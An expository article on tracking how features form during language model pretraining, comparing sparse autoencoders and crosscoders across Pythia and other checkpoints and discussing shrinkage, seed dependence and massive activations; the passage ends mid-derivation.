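# Tracking how features form during language model pretraining by comparing checkpoints

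## Features, checkpoints and the problem of matching them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and an optimizer then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. To track features, researchers take a series of checkpoints from a single training run, break the internal activity of each one into interpretable parts, and follow those parts from checkpoint to checkpoint.

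Loss curves and benchmarks record training much more coarsely than tracking features does. A loss curve plots the model's average prediction error over all tokens, so it barely changes when the model gains an ability that matters for one token in ten thousand. A benchmark isolates a task, but Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) argue in *Crosscoding Through Time* that such measures show only when a model learns something like subject–verb agreement, not how the model represents it. They also found that OLMo-1B's accuracy on grammar tests mostly levels off after about 33 billion tokens, while activations in the middle of the network keep changing until training ends at 3 trillion.

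Studying behaviour alone can still reveal a lot. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of many models. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. But two networks could match on all three and still compute their predictions differently. Feature tracking is an attempt to identify those internal computations.

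### Activations, features and superposition

The models in question are nearly all transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector of $d$ numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

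where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text; the MLP, a small feedforward network, transforms what is at one position. The values that the vector takes on a particular input are the model's activations. In Pythia-1B, a model that comes up throughout this literature, $d$ is 2,048 and there are 16 layers.

Single coordinates of this vector are usually hard to interpret, because one coordinate tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a plural noun". They commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly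 the input $x$ has that property. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some representations are not linear.

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. In superposition, a model represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

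*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. So the scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The idea that large language models represent features like this is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, because coordinates with several meanings can arise in other ways.

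### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large stock, the task is to recover the stock from the sums. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary. The units are latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard form. An encoder computes how active each latent is,

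$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that a latent stays off unless the input matches its encoder weights well enough. A decoder then adds up one vector for each active latent:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

The direction of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, the latent's decoder direction, serves as the estimate of a feature's direction. Its length is the decoder norm. Training minimizes

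$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2\Big].$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The norm in the second term prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, which would not make the activations any sparser. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token.

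Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and one latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. A model can evidently represent things for which its dictionary has no latent.

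Papers often call the latents "features" too. The distinction matters more when comparing checkpoints than when studying a finished model, because a latent is part of the dictionary and a feature is part of the model, and either can change without the other.

### Which models have public checkpoints

Most models have few checkpoints available to study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the model families then in common use and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2 and T5, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM. The Pythia suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 per model. It covers eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same version were given the same data in the same order.

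Each Pythia training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a run has 143,000 steps. The developers saved each model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Eleven checkpoints fall within roughly the first billion tokens, which is the main reason researchers studying early training rely so heavily on Pythia.

| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
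|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 35% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Checkpoint labels in papers can differ slightly from these figures. For example, Bayazit and colleagues label the last Pythia checkpoint "286B", which is 143,000 steps multiplied by a rounded 2 million tokens per step.

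The choice of checkpoints limits which changes a study can date. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families and samples roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing suits the slower-developing skills it studies, but the first gap covers about 7% of Pythia's training.

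The other suites cover early training in less detail but have other advantages. *OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes a release of more than 500 intermediate checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, along with the training data and tools to reproduce its order. The runs are long, so they suit studies of which features persist. The earliest OLMo-1B checkpoint that Bayazit and colleagues analyzed had already been trained on 2 billion tokens. They used the first-generation 1B model because its checkpoints are more frequent than those of its OLMo 2 successor, for which *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267. BLOOM has few checkpoints but a multilingual training set. Bayazit and colleagues used four checkpoints from its 1B model, between 550 million and 341 billion tokens, to study features shared by several languages.

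Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) repeated its GPT-2 training runs, producing five small and five medium models that differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. It trained each model for 400,000 steps and saved 610 checkpoints of each. A step covers 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, exactly a quarter of a Pythia step, so a model at step 4,000 has been trained on as many tokens as a Pythia model at step 1,000. Pythia now has repeated runs as well. Michaelov and colleagues used nine additional seeds for each model size from 14 to 410 million parameters.

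Token counts make dates only partly comparable across suites. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for a complete run of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same counts from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints were consistently worse on general benchmarks and mathematical problems. A complete run finishes its planned schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments, and a mid-run checkpoint comes before that schedule ends. A Pythia checkpoint at 4 billion tokens is therefore a poor guide to how a model would turn out after a complete run of 4 billion tokens.

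### The correspondence problem

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Pythia's step 1,000 checkpoint and another on step 2,000. Latent 4,017 in the first SAE has no particular relation to latent 4,017 in the second, because the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering an SAE's latents, while keeping each one's encoder and decoder weights together, doesn't change the function it computes. Separately trained SAEs also learn different sets of latents, even on the same checkpoint, so reordering alone can't fully match them.

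*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how many features two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share when they differ only in their random seed. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same MLP of the final Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones), once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Adding more seeds reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents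 in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that description as accurate. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer, often non-English words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An interpretable latent can therefore be missing from an SAE's dictionary by chance.

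If two SAEs trained on the same weights share 42% of their latents, then a 42% match between SAEs from two different checkpoints is what we would expect if the model had not changed. A match rate between checkpoints therefore means little without a same-checkpoint baseline, and that baseline depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more overlap with longer SAE training. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

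Later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42% figure, since the dictionaries were half the size, the activations came from a different model, and a match required only similar decoder directions. The distribution is more useful than the average. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as substrings and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of activation space from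 seed to seed, which suggests that different SAEs divide the same real structure in different ways. The disappearance of a rare latent for some word fragment is therefore weak evidence that the model lost anything, and deserves less attention than the disappearance of a frequent latent that every seed recovers.

The model itself has more continuity between checkpoints. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, prove that with bounded gradients, a sufficiently small learning rate and a smooth enough network, a single training step moves the activations only slightly. Directions at neighbouring checkpoints of one run can therefore be compared directly, unlike those in two separately trained models. But small movements can add up over a thousand steps, and a feature that rotates far enough will fail a similarity threshold even if the model still uses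 it. A missing match may therefore mean that the feature has disappeared, that it has rotated, or that the second SAE divided the space differently.

Researchers have three ways around this. They can fit a single crosscoder to all the checkpoints jointly, as Bayazit and colleagues do, so that each latent has one activation shared across checkpoints and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. They can train SAEs in sequence, starting each from the final weights of the previous one, as Xu and colleagues do, so that a latent can be followed by its index from one checkpoint to the next. Or they can train the dictionaries independently, match the latents afterwards by their directions or by the tokens they fire on, and accept seed dependence as a background error that they have to measure.

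## Training one crosscoder on many checkpoints

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) designed the crosscoder to compare layers. If each layer has its own SAE, a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers appears ten times. Their crosscoder takes a token's activations from all the layers, computes one set of latent activations, and reconstructs every layer's activations from that set, so there are no separate lists of latents to match.

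A crosscoder's sources can also be different models. In the same note, which they describe as preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was finetuned from. Nearly all the latents had decoder vectors of substantial length in both models. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of those had no obvious interpretation.

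*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two models with 32 checkpoints from one pretraining run. The paper was published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and remains the most detailed use of the method.

### One activation, many decoders

Write $a^\theta(x)$ for the activation vector that checkpoint $\theta$ produces at a chosen layer for token $x$ in its context. Every latent has a separate encoder vector for each checkpoint. The crosscoder takes the dot product of each encoder vector with the matching activation and adds up the results:

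$$z_i(x) = b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i + \sum_\theta W^{\mathrm{enc},\theta}_i \cdot a^\theta(x).$$

An activation function $\sigma$ then turns $z_i$ into the latent's activation $f_i(x)$. In the basic architecture this number has no checkpoint index: on a given token, the latent is equally active for all 32 checkpoints. The decoders are separate, so each checkpoint gets its own reconstruction:

$$\hat a^\theta(x) = b^{\mathrm{dec},\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec},\theta}_i.$$

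Suppose a latent fires on plural nouns, with activation 2 on the word "teachers". If its decoder norm is 0.02 at step 128 and 1 at step 5,000, it adds a vector of length 0.04 to the first reconstruction and one of length 2 to the second. The two vectors can also point in different directions. Because the firing pattern is fixed by construction, any change over training has to appear in the decoder vectors.

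A crosscoder counts a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it fires on the same data. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that fitted one set of directions to all layers and counted a feature as the same if it kept its direction. In a crosscoder, a feature can turn through 90 degrees and keep its index, which makes it possible to measure rotation.

Under this definition, activations from step 143,000 help determine where a latent fires, even for step 128, because the encoder sums over the whole run. The early decoder vector captures only whether the step-128 activations share some component on those tokens. For example, one latent in Ge and colleagues' larger model fires on "of" in phrases like "with the help of". The activations of a very early model that only distinguishes one token from another would still share a component at those positions, because they are all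 the word "of". Unless another latent already accounts for that word, the phrase latent gets a nonzero early norm even if the model has learned nothing about the phrase.

### The loss, and why norms fall towards zero

The crosscoder is trained to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec},\theta}_i\rVert_2\big).$$

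Lindsey and colleagues used the plain L1 penalty, in which $\Omega$ is the identity. The penalty includes the decoder norm for the same reason as in an ordinary SAE.

At a checkpoint where the model does not yet have the feature, the activations on tokens where the latent fires have no common component that other latents leave unexplained. A decoder vector of length $n$ then adds $f^2n^2$ to the squared error on average and also increases the penalty, so both are smallest at $n = 0$. If the feature is present with size $s$, the error is $f^2(s-n)^2$, and a longer vector can reduce the error by more than it increases the penalty. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the decoder norm as a measure of how strongly a feature is present, and a plot of the norm against training step as the feature's history.

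The penalty has to add up the norms for this to work. Lindsey and colleagues considered taking the square root of the summed squares instead, which gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction across all the sources. But if a latent has norm 1 at one checkpoint, giving it norm 0.1 at another would then barely increase the penalty, from 1 to 1.005. Adding up the norms increases it from 1 to 1.1.

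Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both versions on Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the final checkpoint. They called a latent exclusive to one checkpoint if the other checkpoint accounted for less than a tenth of its total norm. The square-root version produced no exclusive latents at any of three penalty strengths $\lambda$. With the summed version, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to step 71,000 under the weakest penalty and 0.10% under the strongest. The weakest penalty allowed more than 2,400 of the 8,192 latents to be active on each token, which is too dense to use in practice. Still, a count of features that "vanished" between two checkpoints clearly depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

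### What Ge and colleagues trained

They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and took activations from the middle of each network (layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32). They chose 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, which cover the first 7% of the run, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. They can therefore date early events much more precisely than late ones.

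For the 160M model, they trained dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 latents, or 8 to 128 for each dimension of the activation space. For the 6.9B model, they trained only one size, with 32,768 latents, or 8 per dimension. A property that has its own latent in the 160M dictionary may well share a latent with other properties in the 6.9B dictionary, which complicates comparisons. Each crosscoder was trained on activations for 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a public text collection.

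Before training, they rescaled each checkpoint's activations to the same average length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 for the small model. Otherwise the checkpoints with the longest activations would dominate the loss. But rescaling makes decoder norms relative to each checkpoint's original average activation length. If that length grows from 20 to 80, the decoder norm of an unchanged feature vector of length 2 falls from 2.8 to 0.7.

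Ge and colleagues saw this in one of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. That model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and at the start of training the position vectors are longer than the token embeddings. After rescaling, features that exist from initialization looked weak at first and peaked later, whereas in Pythia they are strong from the start.

Their activation function and penalty both depart from the standard ones. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, they write, many weak activations get through that are mostly noise. They switched to JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it clears a learned threshold $t_i$, and put the decoder norm inside the test:

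$$f_i^\theta(x) = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } z_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec},\theta}_i\rVert_2 > t_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The left side of the inequality is the length of the vector that the latent would add at that checkpoint. The checkpoints share $z_i$, but each applies its own gate to it, so on the same token a latent can be on for step 50,000 and off for step 500. Ge and colleagues report that this gating keeps latents from going permanently dead at some checkpoints and improves the crosscoder considerably. But it also leaves a latent with a small positive norm where its feature is absent, because little pushes the norm down further once the gate is shut. A small norm is therefore not evidence of a faint feature. When Ge and colleagues count how long a feature lasts, they include only checkpoints where its norm exceeds 0.3.

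The penalty uses $\Omega = \tanh$, which is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. It therefore approximately counts the active latents and depends little on how strongly they activate. Its average over a batch, $\omega_i^\theta$, estimates how often latent $i$ fires at checkpoint $\theta$. The full penalty multiplies this estimate by $1 + \omega_i^\theta/\omega_0$, where $\omega_0$ is a constant, to discourage latents that fire very often.

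### Shrinkage and late birth dates

The choice of penalty matters for dating. With an L1 penalty, a single latent at a single checkpoint contributes

$$f^2(s-n)^2 + \lambda f n$$

to the loss, where $s$ is the true size of the feature and $n$ is the decoder norm. If $f$ is fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives $n = s - \lambda/(2f)$, or zero if that is negative. Every norm comes out too small by the same amount, and a feature smaller than that amount disappears.

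Let $f = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, so the amount is 0.2, and let the feature grow from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0 over three checkpoints. The same calculation for the tanh penalty gives $n = s - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\,\mathrm{sech}^2(fn)$, which has to be solved numerically.

| True size (share of peak) | Norm with L1 (share of peak) | Norm with tanh (share of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
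| 0.3 (30%) | 0.1 (12.5%) | 0.11 (11%) |
| 1.0 (100%) | 0.8 (100%) | 0.985 (100%) |

Suppose a feature counts as born when it reaches a quarter of its peak. The feature is then born at the second checkpoint according to its true sizes, but at the third according to the L1 norms. Tanh is no better in this example. It corrects the peak, where the function is flat, but near zero it is as steep as L1. Rescaling each curve to a maximum of 1, as Ge and colleagues do in their plots, then leaves the early part looking as weak as before.

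The penalty distorts features much less under their actual settings than in this example. The rescaled activations have a length of about 27, and a token has very roughly 80 active latents. If those latents' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a length of about 3, where tanh is almost flat. With their $\lambda$ of 0.3, a feature at 30% of its peak would be recorded at about 27%, and one at 10% at about 5%. On this estimate, the penalty hides a feature's weakest early stage but barely changes when the feature appears to become substantial. The gate also removes weak contributions, since it sets any below the threshold (0.1 at the start of crosscoder training) to zero. Latents that fire often receive a larger penalty and would shrink more.

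Shrinkage does occur in L1 crosscoders. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents whose decoder norm was close to zero in the base model, which would suggest that chat training created these features. To check, they rescaled each latent's contribution in the chat model and measured how much of the crosscoder's reconstruction error in the base model it explained. A new feature should explain almost none of that error. For some latents, the fitted scale was up to half of what it was in the chat model, so the base model already had the feature and the L1 penalty had removed it from the base decoder. Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test or a second one, which checked whether other latents already represented the feature.

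Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which has no penalty on norms and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model passed both tests. The first test would apply directly to checkpoints, where it would check whether a latent explains any of the reconstruction error from before the latent appears to form.

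### Does the decoder norm measure presence?

Ge and colleagues compared the reconstruction and sparsity of their crosscoders with those of ordinary SAEs trained on individual checkpoints. The results were similar, with both kinds of dictionary explaining roughly 87% to 91% of the variance at the final checkpoint. Forcing 32 checkpoints to share latent activations evidently reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly. The comparison does not test whether a latent stands for the same thing at step 2,000 and step 100,000.

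The second check tests the decoder norms more directly. For each latent in their smallest dictionary, they trained a linear probe at each checkpoint, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the latent fires. The probe should have lower error at checkpoints where the feature is more strongly present. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

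That strong correlation counts against widespread shrinkage. If the penalty had pushed the norms of many features to near zero at checkpoints where they were present, probes would still have found those features, and the correlation would be weaker. But the probes are trained on the crosscoder's labels, so they test only whether the norm tracks how easily *this firing pattern* can be read from each checkpoint. A latent that combines two features could still pass. The correlation also does little to validate the exact point at which a norm rises above its floor, which is needed to assign a birth date. Finally, the check used 6,144 latents, while the main results for the small model come from a dictionary sixteen times as large.

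Ge and colleagues got nearly the same curves with 16 checkpoints instead of 32, with a different text collection (FineWeb-Edu), and with two other random seeds of Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 run differed mainly in the way described above. In all of these runs, most new features began to form around step 1,000. The comparisons looked at the shape of many curves together, not at what happened to individual latents.

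The dependence of individual latents on the random seed remains a problem. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on their two Pythia-1.4B checkpoints from three different initializations. On average, about 70% of the latents in one crosscoder had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A crosscoder matches latents at step 71,000 to latents at the end of training, but training a second one from a different initialization would produce a partly different set of latents.

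### Wrong merges and needless splits

Ge and colleagues found that most latents, once formed, last for more than 60% of the checkpoints, and they take this as evidence that the crosscoder aligns features successfully. This inference requires that the crosscoder neither merge different features into one latent, which would make lifetimes too long, nor split one feature among several latents, which would make lifetimes too short. The loss protects against merging much better than against splitting.

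Suppose an early checkpoint represents all plural nouns, and a later one represents only those that are the subject of a sentence, which make up half of them. A single latent that fires on every plural noun with activation 1 can reconstruct the early checkpoint exactly. For the later checkpoint, its best decoder vector has half the proper length, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every plural noun. Using two latents would remove this error. The reconstruction term therefore penalizes merging two features into one latent whenever their firing patterns differ and the dictionary has room for another latent.

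A crosscoder can merge two features into one latent without penalty when they fire on the same inputs. For example, if a model drops one way of representing plural nouns and develops another that responds to the same words, the crosscoder would show a single latent whose direction turns sharply. Because the crosscoder identifies features by where they fire, it can't distinguish one feature rotating from one feature replacing another. This ambiguity matters in practice because Ge and colleagues report that most decoder directions turn by close to 90 degrees around step 1,000.

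Splitting a latent across checkpoints doesn't change the sparsity penalty. Because the penalty is summed over checkpoints, one latent with norm 1 at two checkpoints incurs the same penalty as two latents that each have norm 1 at one checkpoint. Replacing L1 with tanh doesn't change this. The only thing that discourages a split is that it uses another dictionary slot, so larger dictionaries should have more splits.

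In a dictionary of 98,304 latents, Ge and colleagues found three that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each appears abruptly, lasts for an unbroken stretch of checkpoints and disappears, and the stretches don't overlap. They then searched dictionaries of several sizes for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to this feature. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active, whatever the size of the dictionary, but larger dictionaries had more of these latents, active at different checkpoints. Someone who treated each latent in the largest dictionary as a separate feature would see several features form and disappear, when the model had something close to a single, continuous feature.

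Ge and colleagues say such cases are rare and mostly involve latents that fire often. They suspect that the firing pattern shifted slightly over training, which would make a split a reasonable way to describe a real change. The splits that Minder and colleagues found are harder to justify, because their L1 crosscoder contained pairs of latents, one exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

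Other evidence suggests caution about short-lived latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs. If the same holds for checkpoints, a disproportionate number of short-lived latents won't correspond to any single feature. Before accepting that a feature disappeared at step 20,000, one should at least look for another latent that appeared around then with a similar direction and similar top examples.

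### Cost

Each checkpoint adds a full-size encoder and decoder. A crosscoder with 98,304 latents, 768 dimensions and 32 checkpoints has about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as the language model under study. Using all 154 Pythia checkpoints would require about 23 billion. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which Ge and colleagues identify as the main limit on how finely the method can follow training. They divided the checkpoints among several processors, each of which runs the encoders and decoders for its own checkpoints and contributes its part of the sum $z_i$.

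Training a crosscoder with $F$ latents on 32 checkpoints takes as much computation as training 32 separate SAEs with $F$ latents each. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that with large amounts of computation, a crosscoder needed about twice as much as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. However, it described the whole model with far fewer latents because it did not learn the same ones repeatedly. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much work it would take to match latents across separate SAEs, and how much one would trust the matches.

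Training a crosscoder on fewer checkpoints takes less compute. Bayazit and colleagues fit their crosscoders to two or three at a time. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the model's prediction loss mostly rose by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, and so had less in common, the increase reached about 0.35 and more latents never fired. *Learning to Read Out* applies the same architecture to the weights of the output layer instead of to activations.

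### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan also describe a problem that can affect any dictionary of this kind. In many language models, a few tokens have activations far longer than the rest, concentrated in a few coordinates. Variance depends on squared length, so a token whose activation is 100 times longer than usual contributes as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. A single direction can therefore account for nearly all the variance. At the middle layers Ge and colleagues used, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 93.4% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 95.7% in Pythia-6.9B.

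A dictionary can rebuild that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that don't. For example, if two latents point 60 degrees to either side and both fire with strength $a$, their sideways parts cancel, leaving a vector of length $a$ in the right direction. Infinitely many other pairs give the same reconstruction error, so each training run finds a different one. Removing one latent from the pair leaves an uncancelled sideways vector, which makes the model's predictions much worse. These latents therefore look extremely important, even though their directions depend on the random seed.

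Crosscoders have the same weakness. For the two Pythia-1.4B checkpoints, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the reconstruction. Only 2.7% of the top 50 had a counterpart in a crosscoder trained with a different seed. When they removed the dominant direction from each checkpoint's activations before training and added it back afterwards, the figure rose to 93.0%. The unexplained share of the remaining variance also fell, from 35.6% to 28.3%. Rescaling each checkpoint separately did not help. The overlap for the dictionary as a whole barely changed, going from 69.7% to 66.4%, so the problem is confined to a small group of latents at the top of the ranking.

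This means that Ge and colleagues' averages over thousands of latents are fairly reliable, but a short list of latents chosen for their importance is less so. It is unclear how much the problem affects their data. Their explained variance at the final checkpoint is below 93%. It would have been at least 93% if one direction had held that share of the variance and the dictionary had reconstructed it almost exactly, as Delisle and Tan's did. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to 128 tokens. If the massive activations occur mainly at the start of a text, as they do in some models, longer passages would dilute them.

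The remedy for this problem conflicts with the remedy for shrinkage. An L1 penalty on activations is more than $2a$ for the tilted pair but $a$ for a single aligned latent, so it favours the aligned one. In ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M, 96.5% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds with ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 14.5% for a version of JumpReLU and 9.5% for BatchTopK. But L1 biases decoder norms, and Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK instead. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker and Delisle and Tan saw no such instability. Ge and colleagues' tanh penalty falls somewhere between the two, since it penalises each extra active latent but hardly penalises high activation. Its effect on these latents is untested.

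Massive activations could also distort the norms through the rescaling step. If one token in 128 became 100 times longer than the others partway through training, the average length would rise by a factor of about 1.8. Every other feature's norm would then drop by almost half, even if the feature hadn't changed. When many latents decline at the same checkpoint, checking the raw activation lengths can help show whether the cause is rescaling rather than forgetting.

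Delisle and Tan offer a simple way to repair an existing dictionary by leaving out of any importance ranking the latents whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. In their Pythia-160M SAEs, this excluded 2.4% of the latents in use, and 87% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. In a crosscoder, the test would have to be repeated at every checkpoint because both the dominant direction and the decoder vectors can change.

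## Training separate autoencoders and matching their latents

Adding a checkpoint to a crosscoder means training it again. Separate SAEs avoid this because each one needs only its own checkpoint. But researchers then have to link latents across the SAEs, either by copying weights from one SAE to the next or by training the SAEs independently and matching their latents afterward.

### Starting each autoencoder from the previous one

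In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues train one SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint, copy its final weights into a second SAE, train that on the next checkpoint, and repeat this for each later checkpoint. Latent 4,017 of the second SAE therefore starts as an exact copy of latent 4,017 of the first, and they treat the two as the same latent even after training changes the copy.

Copying reduces the training needed for the series. In an example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million tokens, the next four, for steps 1 to 8, took 5 million each, and every later one took 15 million. The schedule included all 33 checkpoints up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that, for a total of 57 SAEs and about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every SAE from scratch would have taken 17 billion. The SAEs can also be trained while the model itself is still training, because the method never needs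 a later checkpoint.

The last SAE in the series had about the same loss, explained variance and number of active latents as an SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, so the short training runs don't seem to hurt reconstruction. These metrics don't measure whether the two SAEs contain the same latents.

Xu and colleagues track a feature's formation in SAE-Track with what they call the progress measure. They take the 25 tokens on which a latent fires most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint, they compute how similar the model's activations on those tokens are to one another, and subtract the average similarity between activations on random tokens. The decoder norm can't be used to track formation because SAE-Track keeps every decoder vector at length 1.

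### How much continuity the argument guarantees

The justification for copying weights is that the model changes little from one step to the next. Let $x_t$ be the activation for a fixed token after training step $t$, and $\theta_t$ the model's weights. Suppose that the gradient is never longer than $G$, and that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ changes the activation by at most $L\delta$ (the number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant). A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

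$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G.$$

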